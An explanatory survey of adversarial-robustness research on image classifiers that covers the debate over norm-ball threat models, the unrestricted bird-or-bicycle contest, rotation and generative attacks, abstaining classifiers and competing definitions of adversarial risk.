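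Gilmer and colleagues describe a warning sign, hardness inversion, that can expose some faulty evaluations without a new attack. It occurs when a paper reports that a defence does better against a more powerful attacker than against a weaker one, for instance when accuracy is higher against a white-box attacker than against a black-box one. This should never happen, because the more powerful attacker can always imitate the weaker one. The usual explanation is that the attack got stuck at an input where no small step increased the model's error. The network in *SORA* that resisted a single-step attack at 6/255 but not at 2/255 is another example of hardness inversion.

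A hardness inversion shows that an evaluation is incomplete, but a paper without one may still be wrong. Kannan and colleagues reported ImageNet accuracy of 27.9% against white-box attackers and 46.7% against black-box ones. This is the expected order, so checking for an inversion would have given no reason to doubt the results.

### Whether norm-ball robustness is necessary

The usual reply to Gilmer and colleagues is that norm-ball robustness is necessary but not sufficient for security. Carlini and colleagues defended the norm ball on these grounds in 2019. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, call such robustness a minimal requirement for using models safely where security is critical.

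Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also describe robustness within the norm ball as necessary but not sufficient, and cite Gilmer and colleagues for this. In 2018, however, Gilmer and colleagues argued instead that resisting simple random changes that preserve content is a necessary step towards resisting a sophisticated attacker who can make the same kinds of change. Those changes include lines and altered backgrounds far outside any usual norm ball.

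The reply is correct under three conditions. The real attacker must be able to make every change in the ball, the true label must stay the same throughout the ball, and the classifier must be the system's only safeguard.

An error inside the norm ball is useful to an attacker only if the attacker can submit that exact input. An attacker may be able to do this with an uploaded image file, but not with malware that the change would break, and not always with a picture held up to a camera. Mangal and colleagues accept this point. They write that the norm-ball rule is too weak because real attackers can leave the ball, and too strong because it gives them complete control over the input within it.

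A classifier that gives every image in a ball the same label makes mistakes if the ball contains images of another class, as the L2 ball of radius 4.5 around Goodfellow's 7 did. Certification is a mathematical proof that a classifier's label does not change anywhere in a ball, and verified robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which it has such a proof. Mangal and colleagues proved that no attacker who stays within the budget can push accuracy below this share, provided that the true label is constant in the ball around every natural input. They consider this a mild assumption, but researchers have to check it for each dataset, norm and budget.

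A classifier's error harms a system only if nothing else catches it. The guard at the checkpoint, the person who reviews traffic photographs and the bank teller may all catch such errors. Gilmer and colleagues add technical safeguards, such as a voice assistant that alerts its owner to every command and a phone that checks a depth map and a heat map of the face as well as a picture. All these safeguards can fail, but a system that has them may remain secure even if its classifier is not robust.

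Mangal and colleagues ask whether a robust model makes the larger system safer, a question they call relatively unexplored. They cite studies of camera-guided machines in which more accurate image recognition allowed stronger proofs of safety. Models trained for robustness also tended to be more accurate on the inputs where they were robust. This suggests that robustness can help, but the correlation does not show that a system needs robustness to be safe.

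Even when all three conditions hold, robustness in the ball is necessary only for a system that never fails, and a weaker system can still be worth having. Gilmer and colleagues praise a spam filter by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley that still made errors in the worst case but withstood deliberate misspellings, a common trick among spammers at the time.

Researchers also disagree about whether progress inside the ball carries over to other attacks. Gilmer and colleagues write that Goodfellow and his co-authors intended the norm ball as a toy problem whose solution would generalise. In practice, the best defences trained directly for the score and did not seem to withstand other threats. Mangal and colleagues cite later studies in which Lp robustness did improve robustness to other changes, which weakens the claim that nothing carries over. They add that the same mathematics can serve other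 threat models, for example by placing a norm limit on the angle of a rotation instead of on pixel values. Researchers still have to test each new threat directly, because the MNIST network's collapse shows that a network can score well inside the ball and have no robustness at all to another simple attack.

### Two ways forward

Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers either to study realistic attackers or to give a different reason for studying small perturbations.

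Researchers who choose to work on security should begin with at least one real system and, ideally, help secure it. They should justify their assumptions about where the attacker starts and what the attacker can do. The troll could start from any prohibited picture, so tests should cover all of them. If a defence increases the test error, its designers should explain why the application can tolerate that. Researchers should also address simple, likely attacks, such as random changes to an image, before assuming an expert attacker with full knowledge of the model. The paper also considers whether the attacker or the defender moves first, since a defender who sees the attacker's inputs before building a model has a large advantage.

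This approach is harder because no formula can determine whether a change has preserved an image's content. Some of the best measures of similarity use neural networks, which an attacker may also fool. Mangal and colleagues later cited the same difficulty as a reason to keep norm limits, since a proof of robustness needs a precise definition of which inputs count as similar. The forum post *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?* suggests that perturbation research became popular partly because one short equation defines the problem and researchers don't need to know about a particular application.

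As a practical substitute, Gilmer and colleagues propose collecting families of changes that preserve content, such as rotations, shifts and added lines. Researchers would train a model on some families and test it on others, to imitate an attacker who tries something new. The score would be an average over random changes, which is much easier to measure than the worst case in a norm ball. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that this average would not measure how a model performs against a deliberate search. They recommend solving particular problems before looking for a general measure when attackers can choose their own starting point. A contest announced later in 2018 nevertheless used a general task, telling birds from bicycles, and did not limit attackers to a norm ball.

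Researchers can instead present small-perturbation work as a contribution to machine learning. An error that an optimiser finds is still an error, and Gilmer and colleagues think it is worth removing if possible. In a footnote, Goodfellow adds that such basic research may later prove useful for security. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) similarly assigns minimal perturbations to the study of robustness, and gives sensor wear as one real-life source of small changes. Carlini and colleagues also see the research as a way to measure how far models still differ from people. Small changes can push a model's accuracy far below that of an uninformed human, even on tasks where the model normally does better than people.

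## Attackers without a norm ball, 2018 to 2021

Without a norm ball, a program can no longer decide whether an attack succeeded by assuming that the submitted image keeps the original's label. If the attacker may submit any image, someone has to determine what each one shows. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers tried asking people what the images showed, allowing only a few simple transformations, measuring similarity with a neural network, and letting the classifier decline to answer.

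### The bird-or-bicycle contest

The most ambitious attempt was a contest proposed in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018), two months after Gilmer and colleagues' critique. Ian Goodfellow was again a co-author. Defenders submit classifiers that output "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". An attacker wins with an unrestricted adversarial example, a misclassified input that has an unambiguous true label and need not lie near any given input. In this contest, that means a clear picture of a bird that the classifier labels a bicycle, or the reverse.

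Brown and colleagues wanted a task that people can perform reliably on any image and that ordinary classifiers perform perfectly on a normal test set. The task also had to be too hard for a hand-written program, because they were studying the security of machine learning.

*Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) lets attackers submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle, including photographs, 3D renderings, edited composites and the output of generative models. Under this rule, a defence cannot win by working only inside a region that its designers picked. To support the rule, Brown and colleagues say that the usual region, within 16/255 of an ImageNet test image, contains at most 1 in 10⁴⁴⁹⁴ of all possible images. (Their formula gives about 1 in 10⁴⁷³⁵⁴.) This is a weak argument, because nearly all the images outside that region are static that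 nobody would call a bird or a bicycle.

Attackers also get the trained model and its training code. Brown and colleagues require this because they want models that make no confident mistakes, and a secret defence might only make those mistakes hard to find. They bar obfuscated code for the same reason.

Human judges replace the copied label. At least three people look at each image, and it counts only if all of them are sure that it contains one of the two objects and not the other. The object must also fill at least half the picture, with no part hidden or cut off, and it must be real or a photorealistic rendering. These conditions prevent an attacker from winning with a picture people would disagree about, such as a bird riding a bicycle. Defenders can appeal to a review board, which also rechecks every rejected image before awarding the main prize.

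The judging rules limit which images an "unrestricted" attacker can use. A bird half hidden by a branch, a cartoon bird and a distant bicycle are all invalid, although a classifier in use would encounter all three. Judging also costs money, so each team may submit only ten images a day. A team that submitted ten a day for 90 days would still need at least 2,700 judgements.

The classifier may abstain on any image an attacker submits, so a defence can decline to label images that look odd instead of having to classify them all correctly. To stop models from abstaining on everything, the organisers require 80% accuracy on a private set of ordinary bird and bicycle pictures. The detailed proposal is slightly stricter, since a model may abstain on at most 20% of these pictures and must label the rest correctly. The set is private because a defender who had it could build a model that recognised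 those pictures and abstained on all others.

In the contest, a single confident mistake defeats a defence. This criterion is closer to what a security guarantee should cover than a ranking by robust accuracy, which a network can lead even when an attacker fools it on a third of the test images.

The first defence to survive 90 days as an official target wins half the prize pool, and attackers who break a target share smaller prizes from the other half. A new defence must also withstand every attack submitted earlier. These rules pay outsiders to look for failures, whereas defence papers usually report attacks that the defenders ran themselves. Winning would not prove a defence secure. People trust AES because attacks on it have failed, and a winner would have the same kind of evidence, but from only three months of attacks and limited by the skill of the attackers who took part.

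### The warm-up and the missing prize phase

Before offering prizes, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. One searched an L∞ ball by estimating the gradient from the model's outputs, another searched for small L2 changes, and the last tried rotations and translations. The table shows three bird-or-bicycle entries from the leaderboard in the contest's code repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*. Each model answered 80% of the time.

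| Classifier | Submitted | Ordinary images | Rotations and translations | L∞ attack | L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, trained on ImageNet | September 2018 | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADESv2 | January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted the last of these. Their perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because Brown and colleagues had already described a trivial defence that completely stops both norm-ball attacks. It adds a little random noise to each image and rounds the model's outputs to 0 or 1. The noise keeps moving the boundary that the L2 attack follows, and the rounding leaves the L∞ attack no gradient to estimate. An attacker who knew about either trick could work around it. The warm-up therefore showed only that researchers could beat three known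 attacks, and the prize phase was supposed to test defences against all others.

The prize phase apparently never took place. The latest status in a July 2024 copy of the repository's front page (Ecosyste.ms, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*) is from April 2020, when the organisers were checking Qin and Uesato's entry and preparing to launch the full contest. The code was last changed on 17 September 2020, according to an index entry updated in December 2025 (Good First Issue, *unrestricted adversarial examples*).

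### Rotations and translations

An approach that takes less work is to allow a different kind of change and still give each changed image its original label. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) lets the attacker rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10% of its width and height, or three pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attacker chooses only three numbers, the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts. A program can therefore try a grid of 31 angles and 25 pairs of shifts, 775 combinations in all, so there is little reason to worry that the search missed a successful attack. The table shows how often networks still classified the images correctly.

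| Images and training | Unaltered | Worst of 10 random changes | Worst on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, L∞ attacks | 98.7% | 51.2% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ attacks | 80.2% | 19.4% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

Training on L∞ attacks made the MNIST network much worse at handling rotated and shifted digits, and helped the CIFAR-10 network only slightly. Engstrom and colleagues also tested whether the networks failed only because part of the picture had moved out of the frame. With a black border wide enough to keep the whole image in view, a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy still fell from 91.8% to 6.6%.

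Gradient attacks work well inside a norm ball but did badly with rotations. Against the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 200 gradient steps left accuracy at 62.7%, while ten random guesses reduced it to 20.1%. The loss rises and falls irregularly as the image turns, so a search that only goes uphill gets stuck. Mądry was a co-author, and his earlier conjecture about gradient attacks covered only norm balls. A researcher who used gradient attacks to test robustness to rotations would have greatly overestimated it.

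Engstrom and colleagues defended against this attacker by training networks on the worst of ten random transformations of each image and, at test time, taking a majority vote over several transformed copies. Accuracy on the grid rose to 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

But the attacker in these tests can only turn and shift the picture, so adding a line across a digit, as Gilmer and colleagues did, isn't allowed. Engstrom and colleagues limited turns to 30 degrees and shifts to 10% to keep the images looking similar to the originals, though they acknowledge that nobody has a precise definition of visual similarity. Neither these limits nor 8/255 come from a real attacker, but these are easier to defend, since anyone can picture a photograph turned by 30 degrees and see that it still shows the same thing.

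### Generated images and paid raters

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, removed the need for a starting image. Their attacker may use any realistic image x for which f(x) ≠ o(x), where f is the classifier and o(x) is the label that people would give x. Every norm-ball attack that preserves the true class is a special case. In practice, o(x) is hard to determine for a new image.

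They trained a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers and a chosen class into a new image. To attack a classifier, they asked the generator for an image of a 3, for example, and adjusted the random numbers until the classifier gave a different answer. A second classifier, trained along with the generator, had to keep labelling the image as a 3. *AT-GAN* (2019), a paper on a related attack, points out that this check does not ensure the image looks realistic to a person, which is why the method needs human raters.

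Song and colleagues paid five online workers to label each image and took the majority answer. Workers could also say that an image belonged to no class. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority agreed with the official label 99.6% of the time, so the procedure was reliable for clear images.

The group first attacked two MNIST networks with certified defences. They generated 1,000 images of each digit that fooled the network, and the raters accepted 86.6% of them for one network and 88.8% for the other. The certificates guaranteed that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel could cause errors on at most 35.0% and 5.8% of images. These limits are not comparable with the raters' acceptance rates, although Song and colleagues print them side by side. The certificates limit the share of given images that an attacker can alter successfully, whereas the raters saw only images that had already fooled the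 network. The experiment does show that an attacker who can discard failures can generate many valid images. Song and colleagues say that they have not broken the certified defences.

They also attacked networks trained by Mądry and colleagues' method, this time aiming for a particular wrong label. Between 84% and 91% of their images succeeded on handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and faces. A network of the same design with ordinary training correctly classified 95.1% of the images that fooled Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, so the attack had mostly found errors peculiar to the defended network.

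Although the raters accepted the generated images, workers could often tell them from real ones. When workers saw a generated digit next to a genuine one, they picked out the generated digit 76.8% of the time, compared with 92.9% for norm-ball attacks strong enough to have a similar success rate. This might matter to an attacker who has to avoid suspicion, but it would not matter to a spammer or a troll.

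Ambiguity was a problem even for digits. Raters accepted only 48.3% and 57.3% of the generated 1s in the two certified tests. Song and colleagues had chosen questions that are easy for raters, such as which digit an image shows and whether a face is a man's or a woman's. They had avoided CIFAR-10 because its classes are harder to tell apart. The method is therefore easiest to check on tasks that matter little to an attacker.

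Using human raters is also expensive. Testing one certified network took 50,000 labels, five for each of 10,000 images, while a program can score a norm-ball attack on the same number of images for the price of the computing time. A later paper in the same line, *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019), used paid raters for its attack on only one of its target networks, "for cost reasons".

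### Learned distance and the 2021 contest

A measure that matches human judgement would make the raters unnecessary. The usual candidate is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which compares the features that a trained image recognition network computes for two images at each layer. Unlike pixel distance, LPIPS may change little when a picture shifts slightly. In 2020, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi proposed keeping the ball but measuring its radius with LPIPS, and training classifiers against attackers confined to it. But the measuring network is itself open to attack, because an attacker can look for an image that is close to the original by LPIPS but that a person would say shows something else.

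A contest at the 2021 CVPR computer vision conference used both a learned distance and human raters. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes how contestants altered ImageNet photographs to fool classifiers they could not inspect. In the two qualifying stages, a program scored entries by multiplying the share of images that fooled the classifiers by a score for naturalness and a score for closeness to the original under the learned distance LPIPS.

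The organisers used the LPIPS score to stop contestants from submitting difficult pictures found online, which would fool the classifiers but which the organisers considered meaningless for the contest. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes collections of such pictures, natural photographs on which ImageNet classifiers scored below 5%. A real attacker could use them, so the contest excluded one of the simplest unrestricted attacks to reward better algorithms.

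In the final, five people compared each successful image with its original. If a majority thought the meaning had changed, the image scored nothing. Otherwise it scored up to one point based on its average quality rating. There were 5,000 images, so the maximum was 5,000 points, and the winners scored 2,210. The human ranking also differed from the automatic one. In the second qualifying stage, the runner-up had ranked only fourth among the eventual top five.

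The winning team returned to the norm ball, trying L∞ budgets of 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 32 and 64 brightness levels and keeping the smallest one that fooled a separate group of networks. The rules allowed any budget, but the judges rewarded images that looked like the originals, and keeping the norm small was a workable way to produce them. The winners report in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022) that they finished first of 1,559 teams, while Chen and colleagues count submissions from around one hundred. The larger number may include teams that signed up but submitted nothing.

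Human raters gave the winners' images that fooled the classifiers an average quality score of only 2.85 out of 5, counting any image whose meaning had changed as zero. Chen and colleagues' contest was a good test of how to disguise a given photograph, which Gilmer and colleagues would have called a content-preserving perturbation. But the contest had little relevance to attackers who choose their own starting point.

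### Guarantees from abstaining

All these tests measure a defence against attacks that somebody has tried. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) instead proved a bound that holds for any test inputs. They mention earlier work by Kang and others on perturbations unknown to the defender in advance, but their own attacker does not have to perturb anything.

They begin with two reasons why no ordinary classifier could have such a guarantee. Some inputs are so unlike the training data that nothing in the data determines their label, so the classifier must be able to abstain. An attacker who finds one misclassified input can also submit it repeatedly, until the classifier is wrong about nearly everything it receives. Because each copy may look normal and only the repetition is suspicious, the classifier needs the whole batch of unlabeled test inputs before it selects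 which ones to classify.

Suppose the correct rule labels a number positive if it falls inside an unknown interval. The training numbers are 10, 20, 30 and 40, all of them negative, and every test number lies between 10 and 40. Any positive test numbers must then all fall in one gap between neighbouring training numbers. The classifier abstains on any gap that contains more than two test numbers and answers "negative" everywhere else. If the attacker submits 23, 24, 25 and 26, the classifier abstains on the gap from 20 to 30 and makes no errors. If the attacker submits only 23 and 24, the classifier may get both wrong, but it can never make more than two errors.

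Their general method, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples in the usual way.
2. The attacker, who knows h, the training data and the method, chooses the test batch.
3. Search for another rule that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many test inputs.
4. Abstain wherever the two disagree, and repeat until no such rule is left.

This works because the search includes the correct rule among its candidates. If h were wrong about many of the remaining test inputs, the correct rule would agree with h on the training examples and disagree with it on those inputs, so the search would not have ended. The classifier seldom abstains on ordinary inputs because each rejected region contains few training examples.

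For the simpler case in which test inputs come from some distribution Q, the guarantee is that, with high probability,

(share of ordinary inputs rejected) + (share of Q's inputs misclassified) ≤ ε.

The bird-or-bicycle contest had much the same two requirements: a model could abstain on at most 20% of ordinary images and make no errors on the attacker's. In the guarantee from Goldwasser and colleagues, ε shrinks roughly as √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as much data. Here n is the number of training examples and also the number of test inputs, and d, the VC dimension, measures how complicated the permitted rules are. Leaving out constants and logarithms, d = 10 and n = 100,000 give an ε of about 1%. If the test inputs came from the same source as the training data, ε would be about d/n, or 0.01%, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable in their setting.

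The assumptions are demanding. The correct rule must belong to a known class and stay the same between training and testing. If the best rule in the class errs on 1% of inputs, no method can guarantee error and rejection rates below the order of 10%. Rejectron also needs a procedure that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any set of examples, and training a neural network does not reliably do that. Goldwasser and colleagues ran simple experiments on handwritten letters.

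The method has to wait for a batch, so it can't be used where an immediate answer is needed. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a site could classify images at once and run the method on each day's uploads afterwards, but some offensive images would then stay up for hours.

The guarantee also does not set a fixed limit on how many of the attacker's inputs the classifier rejects. The classifier rejects a share of Q's inputs that is at most the share of ordinary inputs it rejects plus the total variation distance between the two distributions, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If attackers supply 30% of the inputs and the rest are ordinary, the distance is at most 0.3, so rejections stay near or below 30%. If nothing in the batch resembles the training data, the classifier may reject all of it. In the image site example, moderators inspect the rejected uploads, so an attacker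 who cannot cause errors can still create work for them.

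## Three definitions of an adversarial error, 2018 to 2020

Judges in the bird-or-bicycle contest would have compared a classifier's answer with what the submitted picture showed. Under the standard rules, a program compares the answer with the label the image had before the attacker changed it. Other researchers compare it with the classifier's answer before the change. Adversarial risk is the probability that an attacker can turn a randomly drawn input into an error, so its value depends on which comparison defines an error. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) notes that there is still no universally agreed definition.

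### What the output is compared with

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions then in use. Let h be the model, c the rule that gives the true label, x the original input and x′ the altered one. The attacker succeeds under each definition if some x′ within distance r of x meets its condition:

- Prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x). The model gives a different answer from before.
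- Corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x). The model's answer differs from the original's true label.
- Error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The model's answer differs from the altered input's true label.

The error region is the set of all inputs on which h and c disagree. The adversarial risk under that definition is

Pr_{x∼D} [ some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r has h(x′) ≠ c(x′) ],

where D is the source of the inputs and d is the distance. With r = 0, this is the ordinary error rate.

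Diochnos and colleagues attribute the prediction-change definition to Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 paper and the corrupted-instance definition to Mądry and colleagues, among others. The standard rules use the corrupted-instance definition, since they give the changed input the same label as the original. Song and colleagues count an image as an unrestricted adversarial example if the classifier disagrees with what people see in it. This is the error-region condition without a limit on distance.

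A one-dimensional example shows how the definitions differ. Inputs are numbers, and the true label is "positive" above 0 and "negative" below it. Each model also switches from "negative" to "positive" at a single point, which may not be 0.

| Model switches at | x | Radius | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always right) | 0.1 | 0.2 | error | error | no error |
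| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | no error | error | error |
| −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | no error | no error | error |

The model that switches at 0 classifies every point correctly. The attacker can move x from 0.1 to −0.05, where the model correctly outputs "negative", but two of the definitions still count this as a failure.

The model that switches at 0.1 predicts "negative" everywhere between 0.03 and 0.07, where the correct label is "positive". Because its prediction doesn't change over that range, the prediction-change definition counts no error. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) raise the same objection to a prediction-change measure in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*: a useless network can satisfy it by always making the same incorrect prediction.

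The model that switches at −0.2 classifies 0.1 correctly and outputs the same label throughout the attacker's range, so it passes the test that defence papers use. But the true label is different at −0.05, and the model misclassifies that point.

The corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree if no permitted change alters the true label. For the prediction-change definition to agree too, the model must also classify every original input correctly. Diochnos and colleagues accept that both conditions can hold in natural settings, such as tiny changes to photographs that a model already classifies correctly, but these conditions do not hold in general.

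### A form with 100 boxes

Diochnos and colleagues measured the gap on a simple kind of rule, the monotone conjunction, which answers 1 if every bit on a certain list is 1. For example, a form with 100 tick boxes might be valid only if a particular 20 are ticked. The inputs are random strings of 100 bits, and distance is the number of bits changed.

They trained a standard algorithm, Find-S, on 7,232 random strings. Find-S starts with all 100 bits listed as required and drops a bit whenever a valid string has a 0 in that position. With 20 required bits, only about one random string in a million is valid, so the training data almost never includes one. Find-S therefore keeps all 100 bits and rejects everything except the string of 100 ones. Its error rate on random strings is also about one in a million.

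To change this model's answer, an attacker has to turn every 0 in the string into a 1, which takes about 50 changes on average. The model therefore looks very robust under both the prediction-change and the corrupted-instance definitions. But an attacker can make the form valid by turning only the required bits into 1s, which takes about 10 changes, and the model still rejects it. That is an error under the error-region definition, so the model is only about a fifth as robust by that measure.

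The measured values followed this pattern in experiments averaged over 500 runs for each list length. But the size of the gap depended on the algorithm. With a second algorithm that kept its lists short, all three measures were nearly equal for targets of 20 or more bits.

### Small errors in a large space

Diochnos and colleagues also proved that, for uniformly random strings of n bits, an attacker can greatly increase the error of any classifier, whatever the true rule is. If the classifier starts with an error rate of 1%, an attacker who may change about 1.17√n bits can raise the error-region risk to one half, and about 2.34√n changes raise it to 99%. These figures hold for large n, and larger ones, 1.52√n and 3.04√n, hold for every n. For strings of 10,000 bits, 117 changes, or 1.2% of the string, are enough to raise the risk to one half.

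The proof depends on how fast the error region grows when every string within r changes of it is added. The strings in the enlarged region are exactly those that the attacker can turn into errors. The isoperimetric inequality for bit strings, a classical theorem in geometry, implies that a region grows most slowly if it is a ball, such as the set of all strings with at most k ones. The defender therefore does best with a classifier whose errors all lie in one ball.

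A random string of 10,000 bits has 5,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of √10,000/2 = 50. Suppose the errors are the strings with 4,884 ones or fewer, which make up about 1% of all strings. About half of all strings have 5,001 ones or fewer, and an attacker can turn any of these into an error by changing at most 117 bits. If the error region had a different shape but the same size, the attacker could reach it with 117 changes from at least as many strings.

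This argument needs the error-region definition because it shows only that the attacker can reach a string the model gets wrong. For example, suppose a model labels every string 0, but the true label is 1 for 1% of strings. Its prediction-change risk is zero, however many bits the attacker may change. Its corrupted-instance risk stays at 1%, because its answer differs from the original string's true label only when that label is 1. But its error-region risk rises to one half if the attacker may change 1.17√n bits, because the attacker can then turn half of all strings into strings whose true label is 1, which the model still labels 0.

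Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the result to any concentrated space. In such a space, every set that contains at least half of the inputs, by probability, lies close to nearly all the others. They define α(b) as the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than b from a set of that size, and prove that a classifier with an initial error rate above α(b) has a risk of more than one half when the attacker may move inputs by b. The proof is short:

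1. Suppose instead that the risk is at most one half. Then at least half of all inputs lie farther than b from every error.
2. By the definition of α, all but a share α(b) of the space lies within b of those inputs.
3. The errors take up more than α(b), so at least one error lies within b of one of those inputs, which contradicts step 1.

Many familiar distributions are concentrated, including those over strings with independent entries. For these, an attacker again needs to change only on the order of √n entries.

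Mahloujifar and colleagues also prove a prediction-change version, which holds however often the model errs, provided that the model is not almost constant, meaning that no single label covers more than 99% of inputs. Changes of the same order then alter the model's answer on 99% of inputs. This applies even to a model that is always right, whose error-region risk is zero. For such a model, the theorem shows only that inputs with different true labels lie close together.

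Neither paper shows that photographs are this vulnerable. Diochnos and colleagues say that their result, like the others proved by then, does not cover the distributions that produce images or voices, and Mahloujifar and colleagues leave to future work whether images form a concentrated space. The theorems also prove only that a misclassified input exists nearby. An attacker might have no efficient way to find it, and security in the encryption game is defined only against efficient attackers.

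### What a model can learn under each definition

In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) asked whether a model can learn to be robust from a number of examples that grows at most polynomially with input length. They call the corrupted-instance condition "constant in the ball", because the model must give the original input's label to every point in the ball around that input. They call the error-region condition "exact in the ball", because the model must match the true rule at every point in the ball.

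Under the constant-in-the-ball definition, even the true rule can have adversarial errors. For example, a parity rule labels a string by whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. Changing any one of those bits changes the true label, so the true rule has a risk of 100% against an attacker who can change a single bit. If the balls around the data join into one connected region, only a constant rule can have zero risk. In a bounded space such as bit strings, the balls always join when the attacker's budget is large enough.

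Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, the true rule always has zero risk, but random examples may not be enough to find it. Suppose the label is either the first bit of the string or the second, and the two bits are equal in all ordinary data. Both rules label every ordinary input correctly, so a learner cannot tell them apart from any amount of such data. An attacker can make the rules disagree by flipping one of the two bits. Whatever the learner chooses, its risk averaged over the two possible rules is at least one half.

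Gourdeau and colleagues generalise this example. They prove that if the data may come from any distribution, no efficient learner can become robust in the exact-in-the-ball sense, even when the attacker may change only one bit. The only exceptions are trivial problems, which have either one possible rule or two that disagree on every input.

On uniformly random n-bit strings, monotone conjunctions are robustly learnable if and only if the number of bits the attacker may change grows no faster than log n. A conjunction of many more than log n bits almost never outputs 1 on random strings, so a learner sees only 0s and cannot tell two such conjunctions apart. An attacker who may change half as many bits as each conjunction contains can turn nearly half of all strings into ones on which the two disagree.

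A learner does much better if it can choose inputs and ask for their true labels. Learning theorists call these requests membership queries. To learn a monotone conjunction, the learner starts with a string of all ones, sets one bit at a time to 0, and asks whether the label changes. For the form with 100 boxes, the learner can find the exact rule with 100 questions, whereas Find-S usually learned nothing about it from 7,232 random examples. If the inputs are images, a person has to look at each one to label it.

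Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the exact-in-the-ball definition because they think an attack should count as successful only if it makes the model disagree with the true rule. Because of their negative results, they also suggest that correctness throughout a ball may be too strong a requirement. Most researchers have continued to use the constant-in-the-ball definition. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), a thesis that builds on these results, describes the exact-in-the-ball definition as much less studied.

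### Counting only changes that keep the true label

By 2018, several papers had argued that a classifier must give up accuracy to become robust. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) thought this conclusion came from the definition of an adversarial error. If two nearby inputs have different true labels, an accurate classifier has to change its answer somewhere between them, which makes it fragile under the usual definitions. They illustrated the problem with images from a study by Sharif and colleagues, in which changing 4.5% of the pixels, or making a change with an L2 norm of 6, altered what the image showed.

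Their own definition uses a reference classifier g, which for images is human vision. A change δ of size at most ε is adversarial for a model f only if all of the following hold:

- f(x) = g(x), so the model was right before the change.
- g(x + δ) = g(x), so the true label is the same afterwards.
- f(x + δ) ≠ g(x), so the model is now wrong.

If the model already misclassifies x, its mistake counts as an ordinary error, not an adversarial one. In the one-dimensional example, none of the three cases in the table counts as adversarial under this definition. An adversarial error is possible if the model switches at 0.1, x = 0.11 and the radius is 0.02. The attacker can then move x to 0.095, where the true label is still "positive" but the model predicts "negative".

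Suggala and colleagues proved that the trade-off disappears under this definition if g is Bayes optimal, meaning that it always picks the most probable label for an input. The classifier that minimizes a weighted sum of ordinary and adversarial risk is then also Bayes optimal, whatever the weights, so no classifier is more accurate. Without the requirement that the true label stay the same, they could prove this only when the most probable label never changes within ε of any input, except for a set of inputs with probability zero.

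The theorem covers every possible classifier and assumes that the designer can minimise the true risk. It therefore shows that an accurate and robust classifier exists, but not that training on a limited number of examples will find it. Suggala and colleagues still think training on attacks is necessary. If the reference classifier is not Bayes optimal, for instance because people misread some images, accuracy and robustness can again conflict.

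This definition no longer attributes errors to perfect classifiers, but it also excludes some real errors. The model that switches at −0.2 misclassifies −0.05, and the Find-S model rejects valid forms. Neither error counts, because in each case the attacker changed the true label.

### When the truth changes and the answer does not

An invariance error occurs when a model's answer stays the same but should change. Ordinary adversarial examples exploit the opposite fault, too much sensitivity to changes that don't matter. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) argued in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that networks also ignore many changes that do matter. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes to images that altered their class according to human labellers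 but left the answers of defended networks the same. They concluded that training a network to resist ordinary attacks can make it more prone to invariance errors.

Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which had learned to threshold pixels, could make errors that the standard rules count as successes. Suppose an attacker takes a handwritten 3 and adds faint grey strokes, at a brightness of 0.3, that close it into an 8. A network that treats everything below 0.5 as black will still classify the image as a 3. If people read it as an 8, the network is wrong because of the same thresholding that protects it from noise. Under the standard rules, 3 is the correct answer because the original was a 3.

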